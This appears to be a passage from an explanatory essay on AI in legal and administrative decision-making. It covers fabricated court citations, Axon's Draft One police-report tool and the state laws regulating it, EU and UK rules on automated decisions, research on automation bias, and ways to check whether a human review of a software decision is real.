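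Many people who file invented citations are also not subject to professional discipline. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of the confirmed and suspected British cases as involving people who represented themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers. People who represent themselves rarely have access to commercial legal databases, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

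Better software should help everyone, but suspensions and bar referrals threaten only lawyers. If sanctions have an effect, the number of cases involving lawyers should fall faster than the number involving people who represent themselves. Nobody appears to have compared the two. The comparison would need care, because judges tend to treat people who represent themselves more gently and may write fewer decisions about them.

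Falling counts could also hide a change in the kind of error. The Ninth Circuit thought false descriptions of real cases may prove more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to study the case to notice the error. In *Leiske*, the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks from his invented quotations but left the false descriptions in place.

Some states want a more specific certificate. Texas has proposed requiring signers to represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule change that requires filings to verify that the authorities exist. For lawyers, this repeats what Rule 11 and similar state rules already require. The certificate may do more for people without lawyers, because they learn from the form that the cases need checking.

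An opponent, a clerk or a judge can also easily look up a cited case, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to spot their opponents' invented citations, and in at least two cases they refused such lawyers fees or other relief (ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*). It is reasonable to expect this checking from a government department or a large firm, but less so from a tenant who receives a brief from a landlord's lawyer.

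### How Draft One writes a police report

Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges often approve arrests based on the facts in those reports. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in many cases nobody questions the officer about the report in court.

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American police wear, launched Draft One in April 2024.

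1. The officer's camera records the incident, and software turns the audio into a transcript.
2. The officer chooses the recording and enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the offence.
3. A large language model, originally a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, writes a narrative from the transcript. It doesn't use the pictures.
4. The draft contains bracketed gaps for details that the audio can't supply, such as what a suspect was wearing. The officer has to fill or delete them.
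5. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system.

The software in *Pintarich* could only merge an officer's figures into fixed sentences, whereas Draft One composes the sentences and can misinterpret the audio. Early in 2026 a Utah television station reported that AI software on trial in Heber City had written in a report that an officer turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but a remark attributed to the wrong person is much easier to miss.

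### What the trials measured

Axon advertised Draft One mainly as a way to save time, and said that officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, had spent 82% less time writing reports. The company also had 24 reviewers compare narratives without knowing which ones the software had drafted. By its account, the Draft One narratives were at least as good as the others in completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. Reviewers could rate these qualities without knowing what happened at the scene.

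In *No Man's Hand* (2024), the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether AI assistance saves police officers time on reports. Their randomised trial covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no significant difference in the time taken with and without AI. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after a three-month trial because it had not saved the time they hoped for.

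The Manchester trial is the better evidence on speed because it had a proper comparison group, but it covered only one department and an early version of the product. It did not compare the accuracy of the reports, which matters more to a defendant than speed.

### Prosecutors and the missing first draft

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. It had seen an AI-drafted report that referred to an officer who was not at the scene. The office worried that officers would miss such errors and certify them, which would damage the case and the officer's credibility in later cases. It did not rule out accepting such reports once the technology improved.

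A 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One also did not keep its original text once the officer had finished with it, so nobody could later tell which sentences came from the model and which from the officer. An Axon product manager had said that the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must give the defence any material evidence that helps the accused, which could include a draft that contradicts the final report.

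Axon argues that departments never kept officers' half-written drafts either, that the officer's final version is the official record, and that the recording is kept along with a log showing that someone used the tool. The recording is a strong answer to errors in the transcript, since a defence lawyer can listen to it. The comparison with an officer's own draft is less convincing, because an AI draft shows what the tool suggested before the officer signed rather than the officer's own thinking.

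### Utah and California

Utah's SB 180, which took effect in May 2025, requires police reports written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclosure of that use. The author must certify that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. Police departments must also have a policy on AI. The law does not require them to keep the draft.

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further:

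| Question | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report disclose AI? | Yes | Yes, and name the program |
| What does the officer sign? | That they reviewed the report for accuracy | That they reviewed the report and the facts are true |
| Must the department keep the AI's first draft? | No | Yes, for as long as the report |
| Must there be an audit trail? | No | Yes, identifying the user and any footage used |

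A tool that discards its drafts can't meet the California requirements, so Axon had to change the product for departments there or lose their business. Under the law, the AI's draft also doesn't count as the officer's own statement. This is fair to the officer, who may have rejected most of the draft, but it makes it harder for the defence to argue that the officer's account changed.

Neither statute specifies what happens to a prosecution if the officer omits the disclosure or the department deletes the draft. A judge would probably treat the omission as a reason to doubt the report, but would not void the arrest.

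### Checking a citation and checking a memory

Suppose Officer Laura Kemp answers a call about a fight outside a bar in Fresno. A bystander shouts "he swung first", and the AI tool Draft One attributes the words to the injured man. The draft also omits that Kemp saw the suspect reach towards his waistband, because the suspect was outside the camera's view and nobody mentioned the movement aloud. Kemp reads the draft at the end of a ten-hour shift, finds it fluent and plausible, and signs it.

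The defence can discover the first error because California law requires the draft and the link to the footage to be kept, and the voice on the recording is not the injured man's. There is no record to check the second error against. If Kemp remembers the movement while editing, she can add it, but the saved draft will show that she did, and a defence lawyer may suggest that she invented it. If the draft has made her forget the movement, it will not be recorded anywhere.

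The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others have shown since the 1970s that misleading details supplied after an event can enter people's memories of it. An officer who reads a polished account before writing their own risks the same effect. Kemp might come to remember the injured man saying "he swung first", and would then testify to it sincerely. By contrast, a lawyer who reads a false summary of a published judgment doesn't change the judgment itself.

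A recording is usually better than memory for the exact words people used, and an officer writing alone hours later also forgets, guesses and sometimes lies. These points favor software that drafts from the recording, but an officer can consult the recording without first receiving a finished narrative.

The American Civil Liberties Union also objects that an officer who edits an AI draft may never have to explain in their own words why they stopped or searched someone. Writing that explanation reminds officers that they need a lawful reason, which is similar to Fuller's cautionary function.

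Carelessness also has different consequences for lawyers and police officers. A lawyer can be fined for signing without a reasonable inquiry, even if they believed the filing was accurate. A California officer commits a crime by knowingly including a false statement in a report, but Kemp believed hers was true. SB 524 requires her to verify the facts but sets no penalty for doing so carelessly, so any discipline is up to her department.

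Requiring officers to dictate their own short account before opening the AI draft would deal with much of this. The account would preserve what Kemp remembered about the waistband and show later readers what the software had added. Each report would take a few more minutes, and the department would have to keep one more document that the defence could request.

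## When a person's sign-off counts as a human decision

Officer Kemp's signature made an AI draft her own report, although she read it at the end of a ten-hour shift. For most other decisions about people in Europe, a sign-off like hers also affects the rights of the person concerned. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

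The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole. If a person could turn 300 refusals a day into human decisions by approving them without opening a file, an organisation could avoid the article by employing someone to click. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wrote that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers keep agreeing with the system and can't show that they assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

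### A credit score as the decision

A human decision-maker can also rely on a choice that someone else's software has already made. In one case, a German woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

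The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer a loan in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

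The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. They left the German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised the scoring. That court had serious doubts, since the provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

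The *SCHUFA* judgment sets no threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. If Price's department buys a fraud score from a contractor, and he refuses 97 of every 100 claimants whom the contractor rates as high risk, the score is probably the decision under *SCHUFA*, despite his signature. But Price might also agree that often because the score is accurate and he read every file. The court did not have to distinguish these possibilities, because the question put to it assumed strong reliance.

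If the department calculates the score itself, the argument about a gap is weaker because one body holds all the information. The question is then whether Price's own decision was solely automated.

### The explanation a person can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

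The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

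This kind of explanation is easy to give for a fixed rule, such as the savings limit in Anna Hale's case. For a model that has learned from data, the department can change one figure and run the case again. With generative AI, one more run proves little, since the answer can vary for the same file. The department would have to run each version of the file many times. It might then report, for example, that the model refused 92 times out of 100 at the £16,400 on Hale's file and 11 times out of 100 at her real £14,600.

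The right that CK relied on is tied to Article 22. If Price's approval counts as a human decision, Hale may lose that right, although other laws will usually still entitle her to reasons. An organisation that does not want to explain its model therefore has a motive to have a person approve the model's output.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

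Whether a sign-off counts as a human decision matters less in the UK than in the EU. A solely automated decision is now generally lawful in the UK if the organisation tells the person about it, lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnic origin. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill would remove the right not to have computers make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data are used. That is a real loss, but organisations also have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

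For the intelligence services, the Act uses a much weaker test. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer always had that opportunity but never used it, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated.

The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more demanding. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

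- review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

This applies to every case, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

Under the data protection guidance, designing or building a system doesn't count as human involvement in its decisions. This is hard to reconcile with *Rogers and Shaw*, where HMRC's notices were valid because officers had set the criteria. The guidance accepts that a system which only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, may not be making a decision of its own. For anything more complex, the same act could count as an officer's under tax law and as solely automated under data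 protection law. Finland openly accepts that named officials are responsible for the process and not for each case.

The ICO also looked at how employers use recruitment software. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making them. In its case study, a manager sees candidates rated green, amber or red, studies the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red rejections are solely automated even though the manager clicked on each one, while successful candidates in the same round get a human decision.

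The draft guidance was not yet final in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was also still to come.

The EU may amend Article 22. The European Commission proposed a change as part of a wider reform, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped it. The member states agreed their position on the reform on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)), and the European Parliament must also agree before the reform becomes law.

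### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and checking creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

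The right to an explanation in Article 86 isn't limited to decisions made solely by automated means. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Hale could use this right even if Price had read her whole file. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

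In July, the Council of the EU (2026) and Parliament adopted an amending regulation that postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

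The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay covers only the chapter containing Article 14. But that chapter also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The better reading is probably that the listed uses are already identifiable, but no court has settled the point.

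### Do people correct the software?

Rules on human review assume that a reviewer will notice at least some of the software's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Jennah Gosciak and colleagues tested this with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, using questions from a set of 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Others saw a chatbot's suggestions, which the researchers had adjusted to be right between 53% and 100% of the time.

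The best chatbots, which were 96% to 100% accurate, raised the caseworkers' score by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. The caseworkers must have rejected many correct suggestions. They also accepted wrong ones. On easy questions, which they usually answered correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

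In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

The design of the review also affects how well people catch errors. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many approval screens similarly let reviewers agree with one click but require a written reason to disagree.

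All of these studies used simulated tasks rather than real people's cases. The errors planted in the Pakistani trial were also far more frequent than a good system's errors would be. That could have made them easier to notice, so the trial may understate the problem.

Research on older algorithms was less discouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory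 childcare benefit decisions had made them wary. But people can follow a human expert uncritically too, so these results don't show that anyone checked the advice.

In a field experiment on roughly 1,900 real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment of the arrested person. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail.

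### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figures on fast review come from the US health insurer Cigna, a private company whose denials are not official acts. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. Software called PXDX flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the denials in large batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

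That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

A class action filed that July alleged that the practice broke a California law requiring individual examination (Associated Press, 2023). The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

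Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It later said the report was "riddled with factual errors" (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report*). It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs misunderstood how PXDX works and when Cigna uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

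The reply is partly right, because a doctor learns little from reading the file if the only question is whether a diagnosis code is on the list for a particular test. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing either. A doctor's review matters when the code leaves out something relevant about the patient, and nobody can identify those patients in 1.2 seconds.

### Ben Green's objection

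Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The requirement then gives false reassurance and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, while the frontline worker who approved the result is blamed for errors. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the plan.

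Human review works under some conditions, and the law can insist on them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. A reviewer is therefore useful when they know something the software doesn't, like the Finnish official who learned that Aino Lehtonen's deadline had fallen on a Saturday. Abolishing the requirement for human review would deprive courts of a reason to question a sign-off given without real review.

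Green's proposal still holds despite this reply, since an agency that has to prove its oversight works can use this kind of evidence. His objection also becomes stronger as software improves. If a model reads a file more accurately than Price does, a second look at the same file adds little, and the reviewer is useful mainly for what they can learn from the claimant.

### Signs of real review

An authority's own records can show a good deal about whether its reviewers review anything.

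| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody read the file, if the time is too short | That anyone read it, since a case can stay open over lunch |
| Rate of changes | That the reviewer sometimes disagrees | Whether the changes were right |
| Access to the file | Whether the reviewer opened the evidence | Whether they understood it |
| Power to refuse | Whether a refusal would stand | Whether the reviewer would dare to refuse |

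Time spent is most useful for ruling out review. If Hale's file has 12 pages and Price approved the refusal after nine seconds, he didn't read it. The log of opened documents is more specific, because her case depended on one bank statement. If Price never opened that statement, he could not have caught the swapped digits, however long he spent on the draft.

The rate at which a reviewer changes drafts is easy to misread. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, and Price changes 20. He may have corrected 20 of the 50 errors or made 20 correct decisions wrong. If the model had made only five errors, a perfect reviewer would have changed 0.5% of the drafts, and a careless one might have changed about as few.

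An authority can get a better measure by mixing drafts with known errors into the reviewer's queue and stopping those drafts before they go out. If Price catches 30 of 40 planted errors, he would probably miss about 12 of the 50 real ones. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and that Price doesn't know which day the test is running.

A reviewer must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities objected to some of the grant terminations, and DOGE overruled him. An authority should therefore record what happened after each refusal, including whether a manager reversed it and whether the reviewer suffered for it. Refusing a draft should also take no more clicks than approving it.

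None of these signs appears in the letter Hale receives. An authority could publish them for each type of decision, as the median time per case, the share of files reviewers opened and the share of planted errors they caught. Hale still wouldn't know what Price did with her file, but she would know whether it was worth asking for the log.
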